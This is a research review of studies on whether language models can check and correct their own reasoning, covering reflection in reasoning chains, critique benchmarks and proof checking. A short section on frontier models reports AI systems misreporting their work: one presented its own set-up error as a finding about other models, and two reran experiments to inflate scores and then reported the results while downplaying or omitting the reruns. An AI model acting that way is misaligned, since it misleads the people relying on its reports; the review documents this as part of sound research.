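When solutions were divided into separate, numbered thoughts, 65.5% of the restart points the models chose had only sound steps before them, compared with 47.5% for continuous text. Restarts from a sound beginning were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as restarts that kept the error. But much of the advantage came from making an error easier to point to. In continuous text, 26.9% of attempts to locate an error were unusable, often because the quotation didn't match the solution, compared with only 0.8%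 with numbered thoughts. Where both formats gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a location after the first error 25% of the time with separate thoughts and 30% with continuous text, while smaller models showed no clear difference.

When the model received an oracle label marking each answer right or wrong, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points. It also fixed 34% more errors than the version with continuous text. However, the model could try up to ten times, and the oracle stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right. Three of the six tests were multiple choice, where repeated guesses would often succeed. Samanta and colleagues didn't compare Thought-ICS with ten fresh answers checked by the same oracle, so it's unclear how much locating the error contributed.

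Without an oracle, the model must notice its own errors, and it seems to get worse at judging its answers as the loop continues. The models accepted 89% of correct answers at the first check, but only 75% over all checks. Samanta and colleagues describe this as a growing failure to recognise correct answers.

The change could instead come from which answers remain. Accepted answers leave the loop, so the correct answers in later rounds are those the model has already rejected, along with newly repaired ones. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 correct answers 95% of the time and the other 20 only 20% of the time. It accepts 80 in the first round. If the rejected answers come back unchanged, the second round contains 4 from the first group and 16 from the second, and the model accepts 7 of these 20. Its acceptance rate falls from 80% to 35%, although its judgement has not changed.

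The same selection would make the models appear better at catching wrong answers, because the most convincing wrong answers drop out of the checks early. The share of wrong answers the models flagged did rise, from 55% at the first check to 76% over all checks.

Samanta and colleagues improved the check for the fully independent version. The model writes questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answers them without seeing the solution, and then gives a verdict. It also passes its criticisms on to the later steps. The table compares the gains, in percentage points, with those from a majority vote over ten answers. The first and last columns of gains come from one set of runs and the middle column from another.

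| Model | With oracle | Without oracle | Vote over ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 29.1 | −0.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 8B | 30.6 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama 70B | 15.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 16.7 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 18.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 14.6 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21.5 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.5 | 22.2 | 5.0 |

For the six Llama and Qwen models, the vote improved results more than self-correction did. One obstacle to self-correction was noticing errors. At the first check, Qwen 32B flagged only 46% of its wrong answers, while GPT-OSS 120B flagged 85% of its own.

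The large gains of OpenAI's GPT-OSS reasoning models are the best evidence here that a prompted loop can work without an oracle. They are weaker evidence that locating errors helps, because Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole answer, produced gains almost as large (14.8 points for the smaller model and 19.8 for the larger).

Part of the gain may also come from reasoning that the models would normally do before answering. Samanta and colleagues left the reasoning section empty when the models wrote solutions, so that all the steps would be visible. The first answers averaged about 540 tokens, while the checks used more than 10,000 tokens per problem. A fairer baseline would let the models reason at that length before their first answer.

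## Records of how reasoning models check themselves

In the prompt experiments, researchers gave the model a second instruction to check an answer it had already given. Reasoning models often start checking without being told to. Developers train many of them by rewarding correct final answers, so this training could have produced useful checking even though prompting alone had not. Because the reasoning is text, researchers can find the answer a model had before a check and see whether the check changed it.

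### Splitting a chain at each candidate answer

Suppose a reasoning model works on the problem about Christina's gift bags and calculates that 9 bags will cost 18 dollars. It then writes "wait", corrects its mistake of allowing for the absent friends twice, and gets 24 dollars. Finally, it multiplies 12 by 2 again and gets the same answer. The candidate answers in the chain are 18, 24 and 24. The text between 18 and the first 24 is a corrective reflection because it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the text between the two 24s is a confirmatory reflection because the answer stays the same.

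In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) split chains this way for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 chains on 1,318 problems from five maths tests: MATH500 (a sample of MATH), Olympiad Bench, the American competition AMC, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American competition. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and a program compared the candidates with the answer key. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and agreed with about 94%.

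More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. These shares understate how useful the checks were. The instructions told gpt-oss-120b to mark every restatement of an answer, so a model that repeats "24 dollars" four times adds three confirmatory reflections. Most first candidates were also right, so they needed no correction.

Comparing the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer is more informative. The table gives both accuracies in percent, averaged over the five tests, along with the share of tokens that came after the first candidate. The shares are calculated from the paper's average token counts, although Kang and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 17% to 48%.

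| Model | First candidate | Final answer | Gain (points) | Tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 2.9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 2.8 | 17 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3.1 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 1.6 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 3.5 | 29 |
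| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 3.0 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 1.5 | 30 |

Every model gained accuracy, a better result than most prompted self-critique produces. Across the 40 combinations of model and test, the final answers were more accurate than the first candidates in 35 and less accurate in only three. DeepSeek-R1-0528 improved on a starting accuracy of 89.1%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo, which also started high, lost accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests. The checks also used fairly few tokens. Even Magistral used only about two thirds as many on them as on reaching its first candidate, while a majority vote needs at least three full attempts.

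Reflection after the first candidate answer added only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points to each model's accuracy. These gains explain almost none of the difference between models, whose first candidates ranged from 61.5% to 89.1% accuracy.

When gpt-oss-20b did its usual long reasoning, checking after the first candidate added 3.1 points. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, a prompted loop added 15.9 points, but the model gave its first answers without that reasoning. The tests differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that much of the larger gain came from reasoning the model would normally do before answering.

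Some of the small gains may come from changes in how answers are written rather than from corrected mistakes. On average, the models gained 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 2.1 on AIME 2025 and 0.6 on AMC, but 3.8 on MATH500 and 6.0 on Olympiad Bench. AIME answers are whole numbers, while many answers on MATH500 and Olympiad Bench are fractions or algebraic expressions, and a program can mark a correct one wrong because of how it is written.

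### Reflection on easy problems, and stopping early

Kang and colleagues report that models reflected more on easier problems. The chains averaged 5.6 candidates on MATH500, compared with 3.7 on AIME 2024 and 3.4 on AIME 2025. They conclude that the models match their reflection poorly to problem difficulty.

That conclusion depends on measuring reflection in candidate answers rather than tokens. After the first candidate, all eight models wrote more tokens on AIME 2024 than on MATH500, averaging about 2,800 and 2,100 respectively. An easy problem takes less text to solve again, so the same amount of checking produces more restated answers. Reflection did make up a larger fraction of the models' chains on easy problems, because they reached a first candidate much sooner.

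Kang and colleagues tested what Qwen3-8B would answer if it stopped at its first candidate answer, which a recorded chain can't show. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. Average accuracy fell 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, and token use fell by 29.9%. The drop in accuracy is close to the 3.5 points that reflection appeared to add.

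The agreement is weaker on individual tests. On Olympiad Bench, Qwen3-8B's first candidates scored 72.7%, but the model scored 76.9% when it stopped at the first candidate and wrote up its answer. On MATH500, the score rose from 92.2% to 94.4%. Part of the apparent gain from reflection on these tests therefore didn't need reflection, which would be expected if the program had rejected some first candidates for their format. On AIME 2024, the score fell from 81.7% for first candidates to 77.9% after stopping. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer.

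### Checks before the first answer

Most of the text in these chains comes before the first candidate answer, and splitting the chains at candidate answers does not reveal the checks made in that text. If the model had noticed the double allowance for absent friends before it multiplied by 2, its first candidate answer would have been 24 dollars and the record would contain no correction.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines checks on intermediate steps. When a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). Useful checking may therefore happen mostly before the model reaches an answer, although these figures leave out checks that should have led to a correction but didn't.

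Other researchers look for wording that signals checking instead of candidate answers. *FoE* (2026) marks any continuous passage in which a model explicitly doubts or verifies its work. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if it refers to the model's own reasoning. Both definitions can capture early checks, but the second, stricter one would miss a model that repeats a calculation without comment and gets a different number.

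### Training on chains with more reflection

Models trained on long, reflective chains solve more problems, which is puzzling if reflection rarely changes an answer. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues cut chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at the first candidate answer, at the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that wrote each chain then finished it from the cut. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting sets, each containing 28 million tokens. All the chains ended in the right answer.

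Training on Qwen3-8B chains cut at the sixth candidate answer gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on chains cut at the first. Better first candidates contributed 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection only 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1 chains, better first candidates contributed 2.65 points and later reflection 1.15. Accuracy was higher even though the sixth-candidate set had about half as many problems (3,405 against 6,754) because its chains were longer.

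Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections showed the models several ways to solve the same problem. This suggestion resembles the transfer claim and has the same confound, because the models may have learned from the extra maths in the reflections rather than from the checking.

Another experiment varied the share of training chains that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%, using the same set of about 6,000 problems. Accuracy barely changed, and the models became no better at correcting their own errors. After a wrong candidate answer, Llama's next one was right 5.0% of the time when it was trained on no corrective chains and 5.3% when it was trained only on corrective chains. For Qwen, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

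Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, produced a similar pattern. It raised the accuracy of the first candidate answer by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Kang and colleagues interpret this as better first attempts rather than better reflection, but the figures would be the same if the models had learned to catch more errors before giving their first candidate.

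### How far the opening settles the outcome

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the answer a model gives from the first step of its reasoning alone with the answer it reaches at the end of the full chain. They counted a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. For 60 AIME questions, they sampled 64 chains per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from Qwen3-8B.

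For the DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 40% lower when the first step's answer was wrong, and the correctness of the two answers had a correlation of 0.60. Liao and colleagues conclude that people have overestimated these models' ability to correct themselves. Difficulty explains some of the correlation, since both answers are more likely to be right on an easy question. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the drop still appeared within each of three bands of difficulty after they left out questions that the model always or never solved. The first step may also be long and contain checks of its own, because the word "wait" did not start a new step.

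To test cause and effect, they planted errors. They took the closing summary of a correct chain, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. In the gift-bag problem, this would be like stating that 12 bags at 2 dollars each cost 25 dollars. They put the altered text at the start of a new chain, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue. The table compares the results, in percent, with those for unaltered text.

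| Model | Final accuracy after correct text | Final accuracy after altered text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

The models usually failed to recover, even though the working still pointed to the right answer. Qwen3-8B also abandoned more than a quarter of the correct solutions, after about 8,000 more tokens on average.

These percentages are equivalent to CL (right answers kept) and CS (wrong answers repaired). At Qwen3-8B's rates, further reasoning would lower accuracy for any model that started above about 56%. But in Kang and colleagues' records, the same model started at 81.2% and improved. The planted-error test therefore doesn't measure ordinary reflection. The added "Alternatively" pushes the model to try another approach even when it hasn't found a problem, much as "find problems with your answer" does in a critique prompt.

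Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, that pairs 53 competition questions with natural mistakes. Each mistake is a flawed first step that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote and that neither it nor a 14-billion-parameter relative had recovered from. They tested eight models with and without the flawed step. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points when given it, a difference of only two to six questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing and had the highest score, 47.2%. A stronger model can therefore recover from a bad first step, but 53 questions are too few to establish how recovery changes with ability.

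### What the checks contain

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified what models do in each paragraph of their reasoning. Their 17 categories separate simple self-monitoring, such as confirming that a result matches, from finding the cause of an error or changing strategy. People labelled 9,841 steps in chains of mathematical reasoning, and a language model labelled another 267,693. The human and model labels agreed well overall but less well on rare kinds of reflection.

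In one example of a thorough check, DeepSeek-R1 had calculated a triangle's area as 81, although the problem gave the area of one part of it as 288. The model traced the error to coordinates it had taken from code meant only for drawing the figure, and started again. Such passages were uncommon, and most reflection was self-monitoring that repeated earlier reasoning.

When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. This result is less favorable than Kang and colleagues', but it is consistent with the small gains they found on AIME and the signs that formatting inflated the gains elsewhere.

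Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the chain after that answer and added a prompt, with worked examples, telling the model to work out why it had failed, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. This suggests that a more detailed prompt can elicit corrections the models don't make unprompted.

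However, Chen and colleagues tested the prompt only on wrong answers, so the experiment resembles one with oracle labels. It doesn't show how many right answers the prompt would turn wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.0% of the AIME problems in their larger set. If the prompt corrected 69% of the model's errors there but turned more than about 10% of its right answers wrong, accuracy would fall. The researchers also didn't test whether a fresh attempt would have corrected as many errors.

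They found signs of progress in a newer model, MiniMax-M2. Unlike the older models, its correct chains contained more self-monitoring than its incorrect ones. Self-monitoring still dominated its reflection. The association between self-monitoring and correct answers doesn't establish that the checks made the answers correct.

All these studies rely on written reasoning, which may not show what determines an answer. A model could reach an answer and then write a check that has no influence on it. Chen and colleagues present their categories as descriptions of the text rather than of mechanisms inside the model. Some evidence suggests that the candidate answers in the text are meaningful. To build their training sets, Kang and colleagues cut chains off at a candidate answer and had the model finish. It gave a different answer less than 0.5% of the time. But they had selected chains that repeated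 the correct answer more than six times, so the model was unlikely to change its answer.

### Frontier models and their own work

Evidence on current frontier models comes mostly from longer, open-ended tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. That result alone doesn't show how well the models checked their work.

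A model that overrates its own work may be less likely to revise it, and greater ability may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. However, a model could favour its own style and still spot a wrong calculation, so this bias does not necessarily mean that it misses its own errors.

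*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clearer failure to check, from an earlier round of Epoch's tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a flaw in its own set-up.

Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a correction either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better training method. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both reported the inflated results anyway; Fable 5 mentioned the reruns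 only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. The models would have received credit on a test of whether they could spot the flaw, even though their final reports were misleading.

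## Comparisons across models: are better solvers better critics?

Lin and colleagues had 17 models judge the same 3,825 answers to find out whether better solvers are better critics. The questions came from 15 existing datasets on maths, common sense, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates), programming and algorithmic tasks (such as counting the objects in a list). Eight models from the Llama, Vicuna and GPT families wrote the answers. A program compared each answer with the key, GPT-4 also judged it, and people settled the disagreements. Each critic then labelled every answer correct or wrong, and was scored by its F1 for detecting the wrong ones.

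The table lists the 15 models with both a solving score and a critique score. The other two models, which their developers had trained as critics, have no solving score. The critique prompts contained worked examples.

| Model | Solving accuracy (%) | Critique F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.0 | 40.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4 | 32.5 |
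| Vicuna 13B | 39.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 41.7 | 47.8 |
| Vicuna 33B | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| Phi-2 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 51.5 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.5 | 52.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 60.0 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 86.0 |

Lin and colleagues describe the relation as linear but give no coefficient. The correlation between the two columns works out to 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.93. Much of that correlation depends on GPT-4, which is far ahead on both measures. Without GPT-4, the correlation is 0.67 and the interval widens to between 0.21 and 0.88. GPT-4 also had an unusual advantage as a critic, because its own verdicts helped determine which answers counted as wrong.

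Even 0.80 is no higher than the average correlation between ordinary benchmarks, which was 0.82 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The result supports the ranking claim, but without a control for general ability, it doesn't show that critique and solving are related beyond what general ability would explain.

### How F1 could produce the correlation

Only GPT-4 scored above 68, the F1 a critic would get by rejecting every answer. The other 14 models scored between 26 and 64, and a critic that rejected answers at random could get any score in that range, depending on how many it rejected. Its F1 would be 17 if it rejected 10% of answers and 51 if it rejected half.

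The correlation among those 14 models could therefore arise because better solvers objected more often, even if they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would settle this, but Lin and colleagues report only F1 for most models. However, no critic could reach GPT-4's score of 86 by chance.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, is the clearest exception to the trend. It solved more problems than Vicuna 33B, but its F1 score as a critic, 25.8, was half of Vicuna's. Without Phi-2, the correlation across the other 14 models rises to 0.88. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on textbook-style text and exercises improved Phi-2's reasoning without teaching it to criticise. But its F1 score also implies that it rejected only about 15–17% of the wrong answers, unless its objections were less reliable than random ones. The low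 score may therefore reflect a tendency to accept answers rather than poor judgement.

The prompt strongly affects how often a model rejects answers. Vicuna 13B rejected 22.0% of all answers when it gave a verdict without analysis. When the prompt asked for an analysis first, it rejected 4.8%, and its F1 fell from 41.0 to 11.8. Its precision works out to about 69% with both prompts, so its rejections were equally reliable.

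Changing the prompt can also reverse the order of two models. On the critique test, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 60.5 and Vicuna 33B scored 24.0 when they gave only a verdict, but with worked examples Vicuna 33B scored 51.8 and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 42.3. Across the ten models tested with all three prompts, the correlation between critique and solving scores was 0.61 with only a verdict, 0.75 with an analysis and 0.79 with worked examples.

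The relation also varies by subject, as the next table shows. The correlations and the scores for rejecting everything are calculated from the published results.

| Type of task | Correlation | Mean critique F1 | F1 of random verdicts | F1 of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.82 | 48.3 | 57.1 | 79.9 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 0.69 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 51.3 |
| Programming | 0.61 | 49.2 | 55.7 | 77.2 |
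| Common sense | 0.47 | 54.1 | 46.8 | 61.1 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 0.45 | 26.8 | 40.5 | 50.8 |

With only 15 models, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance. The other columns give reason to doubt another of Lin and colleagues' conclusions, that models criticise well when a task depends on logic and badly when it depends on detail. They base this partly on comparing each model's F1 with its solving accuracy, and find that F1 is higher in maths and programming but lower in algorithmic tasks. However, about two thirds of the maths answers the models were given to critique were wrong, compared with one third of the algorithmic ones, which makes a high F1 much easier to get in maths.

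The average model did 9 points worse than random verdicts in maths and 9 points better in symbolic reasoning. Lin and colleagues count symbolic reasoning among the detail-oriented tasks where critique is weak. Algorithmic tasks remain the worst by either comparison.

Their test of correction gives a more direct reason for caution about relying on critique. Each model criticised the given answers and then revised them. The original answers were 48.4% correct, and only four models (the two Mixtral models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) improved on that. All four would have done better by solving the problems from scratch. GPT-3.5, for example, reached 51.2% by correcting and 62.7% by solving.

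### Proof-writing and proof-checking

A newer comparison, *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the main flaw in F1 by scoring right and wrong answers separately. It tested 11 model configurations on writing and checking proofs in university mathematics. Mathematicians had marked the proofs as valid or invalid and explained the errors. A model received credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if its explanation agreed with theirs.

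The overall score, called Balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the success rates on valid and invalid proofs, so a critic that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

For 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, Kong and colleagues had the models write proofs and judge 91 proofs by other models. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the models' rankings rather than their exact scores. Proof-writing had a correlation of only 0.21 with Balanced F1, but 0.78 with success on invalid proofs and −0.49 with success on valid ones. The researchers conclude that how well a model writes proofs does not reliably predict how well it checks them overall, although better provers tend to be better at rejecting bad proofs.

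The low overall correlation of 0.21 is uncertain. With 11 configurations, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, and two of the 11 are the same model, GPT-5.5, at different levels of reasoning effort. Judging by the published percentages, only 23 of the 91 proofs were valid, so a few unusual proofs could considerably change the success rates on valid proofs.

Kong and colleagues also tested the models on larger sets, with 245 proofs to write and 888 to check, and the results look different. Ranking the models by their average over all 245 writing problems gives a correlation of 0.62 with Balanced F1, 0.66 with success on invalid proofs and −0.67 with success on valid ones. These sets are less closely matched in subject and difficulty, but they include almost ten times as many proofs to check. The results suggest that better provers are better checkers overall, though they wrongly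 reject more valid proofs.

Claude Opus 4.8 accounts for much of the remaining mismatch. It ranked second at writing proofs and accepted 93.8% of valid proofs, but it rejected only 35.0% of invalid ones with a correct explanation. Without this model, the correlation between proof writing and Balanced F1 on the larger sets is 0.84.

GPT-5.5 at its highest effort had the opposite tendency. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker prover, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

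Better solvers accepted fewer right answers here, though we would expect them to accept more if critics judged by solving the problem again. A proof has no final number to compare, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may have little in common, so the critic has to decide how much detail is enough. Better provers seem to require more.

Models also gave poor reasons for many correct rejections. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but its explanation matched the mathematicians' for only 55.1%. Across all 11 configurations, requiring a good explanation lowered success on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points. This is newer evidence that scoring only the verdict overstates how well a model understands an error.

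Two features of the test could distort the correlations in opposite directions. First, an automatic checker scored the proofs that the models wrote. In a separate test, it accepted 79% of valid proofs and rejected 85% of invalid ones, and random errors like these would usually weaken a correlation. Second, Kong and colleagues chose proofs that Intern-S2-Preview-35B judged inconsistently, which probably lowered that model's score for judging proofs. Because the model was also weak at writing proofs, this would strengthen the correlation.

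### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

Self-critique depends on how well a model judges its own work, which it may do poorly even if it judges other models' work well. Lu and colleagues measured both abilities. They first had 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine tests. Three consisted of generated puzzles: logical satisfiability, Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, and multiplication of small matrices. The others were GSM8K, AIME, CommonSenseQA, GPQA and two parts of MMLU.

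Lu and colleagues compared solving with judging in 21 of the 37 models. They left out the other 16, which were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or reason at length. The 21 came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

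Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts in all three settings. When models judge their own answers, part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that approves everything it writes is right as often as its answers are. Verdicts on answers from other model families are better evidence, because strong and weak critics then judge much the same material. Better solvers were also more accurate in that setting, which supports the ranking claim.

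Better solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of those from their own model family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only the answers a critic accepts, was smallest when models judged their own work, and better solvers gained no more from this than worse ones. The gain rose slightly with solving accuracy when models judged others in their family, and it was largest when the critic came from a different family.

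Lu and colleagues therefore advise users to choose a critic that reasons differently from the solver. The advantage of an unrelated critic may be larger than their experiment shows, because some of the pairs they counted as different families share an origin. All four DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek retrained on text from its larger R1 model.

A strong model might accept its own wrong answers because they resemble its own thinking, or because its few errors are hard for anyone to see. Lu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 12 of the models. They measured the probability each critic assigned to each solver's text, then subtracted the solver's average over all critics. This largely removes differences between solvers, including how hard their errors are to see. Critics still accepted more wrong answers when they assigned the text a higher probability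 than other critics did.

This result favours the first explanation, although the critics also differ from each other. A critic that assigns high probability to most text may also approve most answers. Hidden errors may play a role too, since Zhou and colleagues found that a critic from another family accepted far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's.

Twelve of the base models, all from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, could be compared with their post-trained versions. Post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and reason, raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2 points in Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points in Qwen3. In both families, the post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from filtering their own work, but they were more useful as critics of models from other families, with the larger improvement in Qwen3.

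### Why stronger models may gain little from self-critique

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain less from a separate critique because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases that signal checking appear in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, and these models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Such phrases appear in only 1–2% of solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain from it.

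The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison of four model families that differ in many ways. Samanta and colleagues' results provide some independent support, since the GPT-OSS models that gained so much from a critique loop had written their first answers without their usual long reasoning. A direct test would be to vary how much one model can reason before its first answer and check whether a separate critique helps less as that answer improves.

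Strong solvers might also gain no more than weak ones simply because they have fewer errors to filter out. To gain 5 points, a solver with 60% accuracy needs a critic that is 1.24 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, while a solver with 90% accuracy needs a critic that is 2.1 times as likely. If both gain 5 points, the stronger model is a much better critic, so gains can stay flat across models even as critique improves.

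The gain from self-critique could stay flat even though the stronger models accepted more of their own wrong answers, because they also rejected fewer right ones and the gain depends on both rates. The flat gain means that better solvers did not benefit more from self-critique, but it is little evidence of whether they are better at it.

### An apparent conflict over scale

An earlier comparison seems to contradict Lu and colleagues. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Mind the Gap* that models benefit more from judging their own answers when more computation goes into their pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each one. The researchers discarded the low-scoring answers and measured how much more accurate the rest were.

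They call this improvement the generation-verification gap. Like verifier gain, it is measured in percentage points, but they filter the answers to each question separately, which avoids part of the overstatement that comes from pooling all questions. They also define a relative gap, which is the average over questions of:

(accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

The relative gap measures how much of the possible improvement the filter achieved. The table shows both measures on GSM8K for the Qwen1.5 models, which scored their own answers from 1 to 10 after a short justification. The filter kept answers that scored at least 8. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows the factor by which filtering multiplied the odds of a right answer.

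| Parameters | Accuracy before (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 1.04 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.14 | 6.9 | 1.09 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.84 | 5.5 | 1.08 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.69 | 8.0 | 1.08 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.84 | 8.4 | 1.09 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.47 | 15.0 | 1.14 |

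Song and colleagues say that the relative gap increases steadily with pretraining computation, which is roughly true here despite a dip at 7 billion parameters. The ordinary gap stops growing at about 4 billion parameters, and they note that it shows no clear trend. They tested 21 models on GSM8K, of which 16 solved more than 45% of the problems. Among those 16, solving accuracy correlates at −0.06 with the ordinary gap and at 0.72 with the relative gap.

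Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of measure. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers didn't gain more percentage points, and the same is true among the base models above 45% accuracy. Song and colleagues report growth in a different measure, the share of the possible improvement that models achieved.

A growing relative gap doesn't prove better judgement either. It can grow just because the solver improves, since by the filtering formula the same critic removes a larger share of a stronger solver's errors.

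Averaging over questions strengthens this effect. A question that a model answers correctly 127 times out of 128 counts as a 100% improvement if the filter removes the one wrong answer. The largest Qwen1.5 model had 25.4 points left to gain, and its gap of 2.47 points is 9.7% of that, but its relative gap is 15.0%.

The odds in the last column are less sensitive to starting accuracy. They suggest that judgement improves only modestly with scale, and hardly at all between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They understate each critic's discrimination, because filtering can't help with questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

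The trend also depends on how the model gives its verdict. Song and colleagues tried a quicker method, keeping the 20% of answers for which the model assigned the highest probability to the word "Correct". This filtering raised accuracy by 7.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 5.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Scores from different methods agreed only weakly, and keeping only answers that passed several filters often worked better than using one. A single prompt is therefore a poor measure of a model's critique ability.

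The type of model explains another part of the conflict. Song and colleagues studied base models to avoid the effects of post-training, while all 21 models in Lu and colleagues' comparison of solving and judging were post-trained. When Song and colleagues repeated their test on post-trained models, the growth with scale disappeared for Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. It remained for Llama 2, but they tested only three models from that family.

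Lu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier experiment's use of older model families, since newer ones already check their own answers. But Qwen2.5's instruction-trained models showed no growth with scale in Song and colleagues' test, although that family rarely checks its answers spontaneously. Self-checking may help explain the small gains of Qwen3 and DeepSeek, but it can't explain why the trend disappeared in Qwen2.5.

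The two experiments agree when the critic and solver vary separately. Song and colleagues had Llama 2 models judge one another's answers, and had Qwen2 models do the same. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew as the critic became more capable and shrank as the solver did. When one model takes both roles, these effects oppose each other, so its gains may stay flat even as its judgement improves.

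### When solving and judging need the same knowledge

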